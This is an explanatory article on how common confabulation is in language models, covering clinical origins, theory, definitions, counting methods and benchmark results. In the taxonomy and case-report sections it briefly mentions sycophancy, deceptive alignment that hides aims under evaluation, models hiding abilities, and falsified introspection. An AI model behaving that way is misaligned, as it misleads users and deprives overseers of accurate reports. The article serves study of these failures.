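# How common confabulation is in language models, and how its prevalence is measured

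## What confabulation is, and what "most common dysfunction" can mean

Confabulation in a language model is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Most machine-learning researchers call confabulation hallucination. Readers usually can't spot it from the wording, because a confabulated sentence has the same grammar, tone and level of detail as a true one.

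In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in the autumn. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

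Confabulation may be the most common failure in language models, as many people would guess. This is harder to check than it seems, because the answer depends on what counts as confabulation, which other failures it is compared with, and what denominator is used to calculate the rates.

### The clinical word

The term "confabulation" comes from the study of memory disorders. Korsakoff first described it in patients with amnesia, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of research on memory errors. StatPearls, a medical reference work, defines it as the production of a false memory without intent to deceive. It is nicknamed "honest lying" because the patient believes the statement. The usual hypothesis is that patients are filling gaps in their memories, but the evidence on why they confabulate is inconclusive.

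*Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, describes a patient named Henry whose memory is impaired by frontal brain damage. Henry correctly says that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he sincerely answers four months, but he has been married for 30 years. When asked how he came to have four children in four months, he explains, again sincerely, that they are adopted, which is also false.

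Clinicians distinguish spontaneous confabulations, which arise without any outside prompt, from provoked ones, which answer a direct question. StatPearls illustrates the provoked kind with a patient who is asked "Who was the forty-fourth president of the United States?" and gives a wrong name instead of admitting ignorance. DeepSeek-V3 did something very similar with the birthday.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued for using the clinical term "confabulation" for language models too. A hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses, so they thought "hallucination" misdescribed the process. They conceded that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about chatbots, but find "hallucination" a better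 fit for speech-recognition systems, which sometimes insert words that nobody spoke when the audio is noisy or silent. They limit the comparison between patients and models to observable behaviour, in that both fill gaps with something coherent. A model doesn't have the kind of memory of its own past that has failed in Henry.

The phrase "without intent to deceive" is also less useful for a model than for a patient. For Henry it separates confabulation from lying. Researchers have no comparable way to establish what a model believes, so in practice they mostly check whether a statement is false or lacks support. The US standards agency, NIST, similarly defines confabulation in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) as confidently stated but erroneous or false content, including output that contradicts the user's material or the model's own earlier statements. Some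 researchers use the word more narrowly, but they disagree on how. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between attempts, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for wrong answers that persist no matter what one changes at the time of answering.

### How a text predictor produces a falsehood

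Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting it to predict each next piece of a large body of text. The model learns which continuations are likely. When text follows a strong pattern, as in spelling, the likely continuation is nearly always correct. The birthday of a little-known person follows no pattern. The model can predict that a date comes next, but it has almost no evidence about which one, so it spreads its probability over many dates and produces one of them as fluently as it would a date that appears in thousands of documents.

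Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. Take all the plausible statements on some matter and divide them into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Now imagine the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, on a test that is half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter if one labels as valid every statement to which it gives a probability above a fixed threshold, here 1/|E|. The model's own error rate then obeys

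err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_sort is the share of statements that it sorts wrongly, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that the authors expect to be small after pretraining. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates to each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and the model must produce errors at about twice the rate at which it missorts them, or more. A related result gives a feel for the size of the effect. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once matters because statisticians use it to estimate the share never seen at all.

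These bounds assume error-free training text, so models trained on real text should confabulate more. But the bounds apply only to models that fit their training text well. For example, a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never confabulate, though it would be useless.

Developers train models further after this stage, often to reduce confabulation, but it persists. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention (a reply in which the model declines to answer or says it doesn't know). A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. The same group repeated the argument in *Nature* the following year, in *Evaluating large language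 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also points to training on human ratings as another cause, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

### A catalogue of dysfunctions

To call confabulation the most common dysfunction, we need a list of dysfunctions to compare it with. Nell Watson and Ali Hessami published one in *Psychopathia Machinalis*, which appeared in the journal *Electronics* in August 2025. It borrows the form of a psychiatric manual to describe 32 dysfunctions of AI systems, each with symptoms, presumed causes and possible remedies. Watson and Hessami say repeatedly that the psychiatry is an analogy and that they are not attributing suffering or consciousness to machines.

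The 32 entries fall along seven axes:

- epistemic, for failures of knowing;
- cognitive, for failures of reasoning, such as endless loops of needless checking;
- alignment, for departures from what people intend, including the habit of putting a user's comfort above accuracy;
- ontological, for disturbances in how a system represents itself;
- tool and interface, for failures in turning a plan into an action;
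- memetic, for the uptake and spread of harmful patterns of information;
- revaluation, for the reinterpretation or rejection of the values a system started with.

"Synthetic confabulation" is one of five epistemic entries, and Watson and Hessami say outright that it is the behaviour other people call hallucination.

The framework defines a dysfunction as a persistent pattern that significantly impairs a system's function, reliability or alignment, and it excludes isolated errors. Inventing birthdays could therefore be a dysfunction only if the system does it persistently. This distinction is sensible, but it makes dysfunction hard to measure because nearly all the available data are counts of single errors. The framework is also a little inconsistent here, since its summary of the disorders lists the persistence of synthetic confabulation as "episodic".

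Watson and Hessami tested whether people could apply the categories consistently. They recruited 12 colleagues, of whom a quarter called themselves novices, half adepts and a quarter experts. Each read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose the best diagnosis for each from three options. On average, the raters agreed with the most frequent answer 83.8% of the time. Watson and Hessami also calculated Cohen's kappa for one pair of experts. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.70, which is conventionally considered substantial.

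That is encouraging for a pilot, but the 83.8% agreement should be compared with what chance would produce. Each rater's own vote helps decide which answer is the most frequent, so agreement can't fall very low. If twelve people chose at random among three options, about 48% of their votes would match the most frequent answer. The raters also never chose among all 32 categories at once, and synthetic confabulation was an option for only two of the 20 incidents. In one, xAI's chatbot Grok began praising Hitler in July 2025. In the other, Google's Bard chatbot falsely claimed at its debut in February 2023 that the James Webb telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system.

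The pilot measured agreement about labels. Watson and Hessami did not measure how often any of the 32 dysfunctions occurs in any model, and their material could not have shown this because they picked the incidents to illustrate the categories. Several incidents don't involve a language model, such as the 2012 trading software failure that cost Knight Capital 440 million dollars. Live Science's *There are 32 different ways AI can go rogue, scientists say* blurred the distinction by calling hallucination "a common phenomenon" while reporting on the framework. That description is fair as general knowledge, but it isn't a finding of the study.

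### Frequency and severity

Watson and Hessami judge which systems are prone to which problems, and how serious those problems are. They describe basic language models, which have little autonomy, as prone mainly to the simpler epistemic errors, and expect the more serious disorders in systems that act on their own. They rate the systemic risk of synthetic confabulation, the failure that looks most typical of present chatbots, as "Low", the lowest of four levels. Only two entries are rated "Critical", the highest level: the spread of misalignment from one AI system to others, and the hypothetical case of a system that discards human values altogether.

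The framework presents these ratings as presumptions about how far a disorder could spread or corrupt a system, and they don't measure harm to the person reading the answer. Its illustration of synthetic confabulation is the lawyer who used ChatGPT for legal research and received fictitious cases with invented quotations. NIST gives the example of a confabulated summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much damage it does. The most common failure is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous, and safety researchers shouldn't decide where to spend their time based on frequency alone.

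### Has anyone counted the diagnoses?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have examined a range of models and reported how many qualify for each diagnosis in Psychopathia Machinalis or a comparable taxonomy.

The nearest work is a set of case reports. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) adapts the format doctors use to write up single patients and documents 20 cases of odd model behaviour in five categories. None of the 20 is called confabulation, though some are similar, such as "calibration decay", in which a model keeps its confident tone as a conversation grows, even after the factual basis for that confidence is gone. The mix of cases doesn't show how common each behaviour is, and all eight field observations concern a single agent, Hazel_OC. In medicine, too, case reports establish that a condition exists, and other kinds of study measure how common it is. The companion paper,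 *Model Medicine* (2026), sets out diagnostic criteria for five core syndromes, including deceptive alignment (good behaviour under evaluation that hides other aims) and a spectrum from flattery to active deception.

Some researchers have given models tests designed for people. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients for up to four weeks, then had them complete standard psychometric questionnaires. The scores describe how models answer questions written for humans, not how often the models malfunction. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes three criteria that a machine state should meet before anyone equates it with a human psychiatric process.

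Confabulation's rank in any future count will also depend on how dysfunctions are classified. Jeong classifies them by cause, so two models that both hallucinate can have different conditions. One may hallucinate because its training data contain errors, and the other because it is instructed to answer regardless of confidence. Watson and Hessami classify by behaviour, but they too list falsehoods under several headings. A model that misreports its own reasoning has "falsified introspection", and one that claims a childhood in Ohio has "hallucination of origin". Both would be confabulation under the broad definition, a false statement presented as fact. Confabulation would therefore rank higher if these categories were merged than if they were kept separate, even if the models behaved the same.

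### Four readings of the claim

Without a direct count, the claim that confabulation is the most common dysfunction has to rest on other evidence. Which evidence is relevant depends on what the claim means, and it could mean at least four things.

"Most common" may mean that every tested model confabulates. This sense counts models, and the evidence for it would be a shared test on which each model confabulates at least once. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* recounts a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs, if hallucination means any mismatch with a formally defined truth. But the proof doesn't show how often users meet inputs that cause hallucination. Universality is also a poor basis for ranking dysfunctions, because others might occur in every model too, and they would all tie for first place. Counting only the models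 that confabulate often enough to impair their use could break the tie, and would be closer to Watson and Hessami's definition, but the result would depend on the threshold chosen.

A more demanding claim is that confabulation has the highest rate among the misbehaviours that researchers track. Testing this requires measuring several failures in the same models, on the same conversations, with the same denominator. Separate benchmarks can't establish it. If one test finds confabulation in 30% of answers to obscure trivia, and another finds sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, in 20% of replies to leading questions, the two figures mostly reflect how hard each set of questions was. Some failures also have more opportunities to occur than others. Nearly any reply that states a fact can contain a confabulation, while a model can hide its abilities only when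 those abilities are relevant. Confabulation may therefore have the highest rate per reply but not per opportunity, and it seems reasonable to care about either rate.

"Most common dysfunction" might also mean that confabulation makes up most of a model's failures. Testing this requires a representative sample of failures, sorted into categories that don't overlap, which accuracy scores can't provide. *The Character of Confabulation* illustrates the problem with a very small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. The study examined 200 answers and counted both elaborate fabrications and brief wrong answers as confabulation. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%. With reasoning off, it got 3% right and declined to answer 69%. Confabulation therefore accounted for about four fifths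 of failures with reasoning on, but most failures with reasoning off were refusals. One very small model can't represent the rest, but the result shows that the most common failure can depend on one setting. "Most" is also ambiguous, because confabulation could be the largest category of failure and still account for less than half.

Finally, "most common dysfunction" could mean that confabulation accounts for more reported incidents than any other dysfunction, which is probably how newspaper readers understand it. Showing this would require a database of incidents with consistent rules for including them and assigning causes. Such a database reflects what people notice and report. An invented court case is easy to catch because the other side's lawyers will look it up, and the correction goes on the public record, while an invented detail in a private conversation may convince the user and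 never be discovered. Incident counts also don't include the total number of uses, so a rising count could mean worse models or more people using them.

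## Deciding what counts as a confabulation

All four readings of the claim need a rule for deciding whether an answer is a confabulation, and researchers don't agree on one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* audits 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Any factual error counts as a hallucination in 40% of the papers, only confident or plausible errors in 35%, output that departs from a supplied document in 21%, and output that contradicts itself in 4%. Two research groups could therefore grade the same answers and publish very different rates, each correct by its own definition.

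The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four had done this in their own work.

### Errors of fact and departures from a source

The most familiar test compares an answer with an established fact. It needs questions with settled answers, so many benchmarks consist of trivia. Researchers call this kind of correctness "factuality" and use "faithfulness" for agreement with a text that the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary claiming that the FDA rejected the vaccine is unfaithful, and a grader can see this without knowing anything about vaccines.

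The two tests can disagree. If the article is wrong, a summary that repeats its error is faithful but false. If the summary adds a true detail that the model learned in training, a strict faithfulness test will mark that detail as unsupported.

Many papers also divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic ones contradict the material the model was given. For example, Kalai et al. asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the question has only one. Papers define "extrinsic" in different ways. Earlier surveys used it for content that the source can't confirm, while Cossio and Kalai et al. use it for content that contradicts the training data or the outside world. The true detail added to the summary would be extrinsic only in the older sense.

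Other researchers reserve "confabulation" for cases where the model had no basis for an answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models that can process video, uses the word whenever a model answers an unanswerable question instead of abstaining. Its researchers classified about 100 such failures from each of six models. In 87–99% of them the model described something that wasn't in the video, so bad reasoning about real footage was rarely the only cause. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, define confabulation as fabricating facts about unknown entities. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) limits it to inventing content foreign to the subject, and classes incorrect claims within the right conceptual frame as "factual errors". A wrong date for a real event would presumably be a factual error under this definition.

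The clinical evidence gives only weak support for defining confabulation as answering the unanswerable. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) studied 16 patients with severe amnesia. They asked nearly all of them 15 questions about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "Where is Premont?" The patients who confabulated showed no increased tendency to answer these questions. Failure to abstain may still be useful to measure in a model.

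### Asking the same question again

Researchers can learn little from a single wrong answer about why the model got it wrong. They can learn more by repeating the question, and two influential definitions of confabulation depend on how the model then answers.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines confabulations as arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices). For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might sometimes give the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. The definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception, on the grounds that these have a different cause.

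To measure arbitrariness, the researchers sample ten answers to a question and group together those that mean the same thing. Two answers share a group if each implies the other. In the simpler version of the method, the semantic entropy is then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that fall in group i. If all ten answers mean the same, H is zero. It rises as the answers spread over more groups, and a high value suggests confabulation.

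The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the method can be used on questions nobody has checked, but it can also flag true answers. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were acceptable, but the grouping step treated them as different meanings. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method scored 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score covers all wrong answers, including the consistent errors that the method isn't meant to catch.

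This definition is still in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes confabulated responses as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated generations. But *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses the word for errors that persist, which is nearly the opposite. Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both that paper and the semantic entropy paper, so the term's meaning varies even within one researcher's publications.

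The newer study, from October 2026, used factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two benchmarks with short, checkable answers. The researchers put them to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They rewrote each question in 30 ways that added no hints, and combined the rewordings with three instructions about the form of the answer and five settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. The full grid has 450 combinations. If the model failed on the original question, the researchers gave that question one of three labels:

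- semantic illusion, if the model answered correctly under at least one other condition;
- expressed uncertainty, if it was never correct but admitted uncertainty at least once;
- confabulation, if it was wrong every time and never admitted uncertainty.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Calling a model's error a semantic illusion implies that the model also has the relevant information but fails to apply it.

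Of the questions that the models failed, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added a fourth instruction, telling the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulation fell to 4%, expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, and semantic illusion barely changed, at 64%. These are shares of failed questions in a purpose-built set, so they don't measure how often either model confabulates in use. The category is also sensitive to the prompt, since one extra instruction moved almost nine tenths of the confabulations out of it.

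The models may still confabulate on the relabeled questions, since a single "I don't know" is enough to change a question's label, even if the model invents an answer under every other condition. The threshold for semantic illusion is just as low. On questions with that label, the median share of rewordings that produced a correct answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama.

Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, so one correct answer in hundreds is weak evidence that a model has the information. If a model has no information about a person's birthday and picks a date at random each time, the chance that it gets the right date at least once in 450 independent attempts is 1 − (364/365)⁴⁵⁰, or about 71%. The study would then label it as having the information. Real attempts aren't independent, and many trivia questions have far more than 365 possible answers, so the effect in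 the study is probably much smaller.

The researchers treat the confabulation share as an upper bound on what the model can't access, because further rewordings can only move questions out of the category. But ten rewordings give nearly the same labels as 30, with a kappa of about 0.8.

Some evidence also suggests that the distinction matters for fixing errors. The study tested seven existing methods that look for signs of uncertainty in a model. Without the "I don't know" instruction, the correction methods among them fixed an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. The detection methods gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, which most of the surveyed authors would not call hallucination. A detector could therefore look successful by flagging answers in which the model had already said it was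 unsure.

### Elaborate inventions and brief wrong answers

*The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sorts wrong answers by how the model delivers them. It draws on a 1987 study by Kopelman of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. In the paper's account, Kopelman's spontaneous confabulations are confident, elaborate and coherent, while provoked ones are briefer wrong answers to direct questions. The paper turns these features into three quantities that a computer can calculate:

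- token-level entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words or pieces of words, and stands in for confident delivery;
- an elaboration ratio, which stands in for the amount of story around the answer;
- the gap between the confidence that the model reports and its actual confidence, which stands in for a failure to monitor itself.

These measures sort answers into six categories. The sorting agreed substantially with hand labels on 50 examples (kappa = 0.71). With reasoning on, the small DeepSeek model had a confabulation rate of 66%, made up of 29 percentage points of spontaneous confabulation (elaborate inventions) and 37 of provoked confabulation (short wrong answers). A researcher who counted only elaborate inventions would therefore report a rate of 29% instead of 66%.

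The clinical labels are questionable here because every answer in the experiment responded to a trivia question, so every confabulation was literally provoked. Schnider and colleagues objected to such definitions in 1996, on the grounds that descriptions such as "elaborate" are arbitrary and not necessarily related to whether anything prompted the confabulation. They classed patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they acted on their inventions. For example, a man who said he was due to address parliament would qualify if he packed his suitcase to go. One woman in their study confabulated floridly in conversation and walked out of a test session to watch over children who had long since grown up, yet she produced no false words in the memory test. A language model answering trivia does nothing really comparable to this. "Elaborate" and "brief" would be safer names for what the paper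 measures.

"Confident" is ambiguous too. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* treats an answer as confident if it expresses no doubt, while token-level entropy measures the probabilities behind the words. The two can disagree. A guessed birthday has high entropy, for example, but the reply "3 July" sounds certain. The wording matters more to the reader.

### One wrong year under each definition

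The thesis question from Kalai and colleagues shows why the choice of definition matters. Adam Tauman Kalai completed his thesis at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001, but ChatGPT dated it to 2002. This is a factual error under any definition that compares answers with the record. Whether it is also a confabulation under the two resampling definitions depends on how the model would answer if asked the same question repeatedly.

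| Answers on repeated asking | Confabulation, if the error must be arbitrary? | Confabulation, if the error must persist? |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 every time | No, a consistent error | Yes |
| 2002, 2005 and 2007, but never 2001 | Yes | Yes |
| 2002 at first, 2001 on some later attempts | Yes | No, a semantic illusion |
| 2002 at first, sometimes "I don't know", never 2001 | Depends on how one treats abstentions | No, expressed uncertainty |

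The two definitions agree only on the second row. A study using one would exclude many of the errors that a study using the other was designed to count, so the two studies' rates can't be compared or added together.

The wording of the reply also matters. "Possibly 2002" is an error if any incorrect answer counts, but not if only confident ones do. A bare "2002" resembles the provoked type in *The Character of Confabulation*, while the same year inside a paragraph about the thesis committee would be closer to the spontaneous type. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* would probably call the wrong year a factual error in either case, because a year is the right kind of answer.

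Now suppose the user pastes in a library record with the question. If the record gives the correct year, 2001, and the model answers 2002, the answer is both false and unfaithful to the record. If the record contains a misprint and the model repeats it, the answer is false but faithful, and it seems odd to call this confabulation when the model had a source. If the record omits the year and the model supplies 2001 from its training, the answer is true but the record doesn't support it. If the user asked for information from the record alone, the model should have said that the year wasn't there.

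The broad definition has a practical advantage for measuring prevalence, because a grader needs only one answer and a reliable reference to decide whether a statement is false or unsupported and whether the model presented it as fact. Users also normally see only one answer. Resampling is better suited to finding out why an error occurred and what might fix it.

### Counting answers and counting claims

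Even with an agreed definition, researchers have to choose whether to count responses or individual claims. ChatGPT's reply about the thesis gave a title, a year and a university, and only the university was right. DeepSeek and Llama got all three wrong. The confabulation rate is 100% at the response level, because all three responses contained at least one confabulation, and 89% at the claim level, because eight of the nine claims were false.

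Kalai and colleagues count any response with one or more falsehoods as an error, but note that counting the errors would be natural for open-ended requests such as a biography. The semantic entropy researchers did this with GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which they split into 150 factual claims and labelled true or false. Splitting the text also requires judgement, because "completed in 2002 at CMU" could be one claim or two. When a model does the splitting, its mistakes also affect the measured rate.

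The response-level rate rises steeply with length. If each claim has a probability p of being false and errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of a model's claims are false, an answer with one claim has a 2% chance of containing an error. The chance rises to 18% with 10 claims, 45% with 30, and 87% with 100, even though the model's accuracy per claim stays the same.

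Counting by claim can make long answers look better than short ones, because long answers often add easy facts to a difficult one. Suppose a question asks for one obscure fact, which the model gets wrong 10% of the time. If the model states only that fact, the rate is 10% whether we count by claim or by response. If it adds 29 easy background claims, each with a 0.5% chance of being false, the claim-level rate falls to 0.8% and the response-level rate rises to 22%, although the model still gets the obscure fact wrong 10% of the time.

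Claim-level rates also depend on how researchers average them. For example, a model might give one answer with only one claim, which is false, and another with 29 claims, all true. Pooling all the claims gives a rate of 1 in 30, or about 3%, because longer answers get more weight. Calculating a rate for each answer and then averaging those rates gives 50%, because every answer counts equally.

Errors aren't independent. A model that confuses two people may get the birthplace, employer and dates all wrong. This clustering puts the errors in fewer answers, so the response-level rate will be lower than the formula predicts.

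OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both claim-level and response-level error rates for four older models. For the reasoning model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and the average response contained 7.7 correct claims, which implies nearly nine claims in total. If errors were independent and every response had that length, about 70% of responses would contain an incorrect claim. OpenAI reported that 22.0% of responses contained a major incorrect claim, whereas the claim-level figure also includes minor ones. The difference could come from this narrower criterion, from errors clustering in the same responses, or from variation in response length, and the chart doesn't show how much each contributes.

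The same chart shows that the unit can change which model looks better. GPT-4o's share of wrong claims (12.9%) was slightly higher than o3's, but its share of responses with a major error (20.6%) was slightly lower. Its responses were shorter, with 6.8 correct claims on average. These differences are small, and the chart gives no margins of error, so they don't establish that either model was more accurate.

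Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. Their general measure is the share of responses that contain at least one hallucination. Their "breakdown" measure is the share of claims in each response that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support. Gemini models, which tend to write at length, could do badly on the general measure, but the breakdown results suggested that they weren't substantially more prone to fabrication than GPT models.

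## Testing what a model says when it does not know

In a closed-book test, a model answers short factual questions from its training alone. One advantage is that each answer contains only one claim, so researchers get the same rate whether they count answers or claims. The test also records how often the model abstains, which matters because a model can avoid confabulating either by knowing the answer or by admitting that it doesn't.

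### How a closed-book test works

Researchers collect questions with one short answer that anyone can check, such as a date, a name or a number. SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 of them, including one about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The researchers put each question to the model with web search and other tools switched off. A grader, usually another language model, compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it as correct, wrong or abstained. The researchers then calculate a rate from the three counts.

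A test without search measures what the model has retained from training and how it responds when it doesn't know the answer, so the result doesn't describe a chatbot that looks things up. But searches can also fail, and Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when that happens.

### Three rates from the same replies

Let c, w and a be the numbers of correct, wrong and abstained replies. Researchers use at least three different formulas for the rate of confabulation:

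wrong over all = w / (c + w + a)

wrong over attempted = w / (c + w)

wrong over not-correct = w / (w + a)

Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 questions. Model A gets 700 right and 250 wrong, and abstains on 50. Model B gets 300 right and 300 wrong, and abstains on 400.

| Rate | What it estimates | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong over all | The chance that a question gets a wrong answer | 250/1,000 = 25% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
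| Wrong over attempted | The chance that an answer is wrong, given that the model answers | 250/950 = 26.3% | 300/600 = 50% |
| Wrong over not-correct | The chance that the model answers wrongly, given that it doesn't answer correctly | 250/300 = 83.3% | 300/700 = 42.9% |

Model A looks better on wrong-over-all and wrong-over-attempted but far worse on wrong-over-not-correct, because it knows much more than model B but nearly always guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer should look at wrong-over-attempted, which shows that half of model B's answers are false. Wrong-over-not-correct is more useful for studying whether models admit ignorance.

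The choice of formula can decide which of two models appears to confabulate more. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on several models at their default settings. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly and about 28% wrongly, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% correctly and about 30% wrongly. As a share of the questions each model attempted, wrong answers made up about 28% for Gemini and 45% for Claude. As a share of the questions each model did not get right, whether wrong or unanswered, they made up more than 90% for Gemini and about 48% for Claude. Claude therefore looks worse by the first measure and Gemini by the second, although the researchers did not design this as a controlled comparison of models.

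Wrong over not-correct can also rise when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 200 of the questions it used to abstain on, and nothing else changes. It still gives 300 wrong answers, so wrong over all stays at 30%, and wrong over attempted falls to 37.5%. But wrong over not-correct rises from 42.9% to 60%, because the denominator now includes fewer abstentions.

None of the three rates is much use without the model's accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly. A model that abstains on every question scores zero on wrong over all and on wrong over not-correct. The other rate is undefined because the model attempted no answers. Accuracy also lets us convert between the rates, since wrong over all equals wrong over not-correct multiplied by one minus accuracy.

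Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. "Humanity's Last Exam", which introduces a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports it as a possible indicator of confabulation. But it is not a substitute for testing what a model says when it does not know. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero.

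### AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA is still in use, but AA-Omniscience has taken over much of its role in comparing new models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers published a tenth of the questions and kept the rest private so that developers can't train models on them. Google has built a newer factuality benchmark that checks models' own knowledge against Wikipedia. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends paying attention to its "hedging rate", because a model that hedges more may be more useful to journalists.

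For AA-Omniscience, an automated system built on GPT-5 wrote questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For example, several cases might fit a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, so the system revised it to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because the answer is a detail of the source and not knowledge of the subject.

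Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried them on models from many leading laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough. The benchmark therefore separates strong models well, but its questions concentrate on what models don't know, so its rates don't measure how often a model confabulates on ordinary questions. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-5's wording may favour related models, and that many sources come from English-speaking countries.

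The instructions tell the model to give only the answer. They add that if it doesn't know, or needs more context or tools, saying so is better than answering wrongly. The model therefore produced the remaining confabulations despite explicit permission to abstain.

A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply expressing uncertainty is marked as not attempted. Some marks are debatable. Under the grading instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the answer is version 1.5.0 of a piece of software, although it looks more like an incomplete answer than a confabulation.

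If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained replies, the two main measures are

Omniscience Index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not correct, including partial answers. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it. In the example above, model A would score 45 and model B would score 0.

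When the benchmark launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. No model came close to abstaining on every question. The one that abstained most still attempted 42% of them.

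### Figures from 2026

In June 2026, a personal blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), quoted AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported a far lower rate for that Google model. Artificial Analysis' own results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, confirms the November figure, rounded to 4%. Gemini 4 Argon also has a rate of 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate at 8%.

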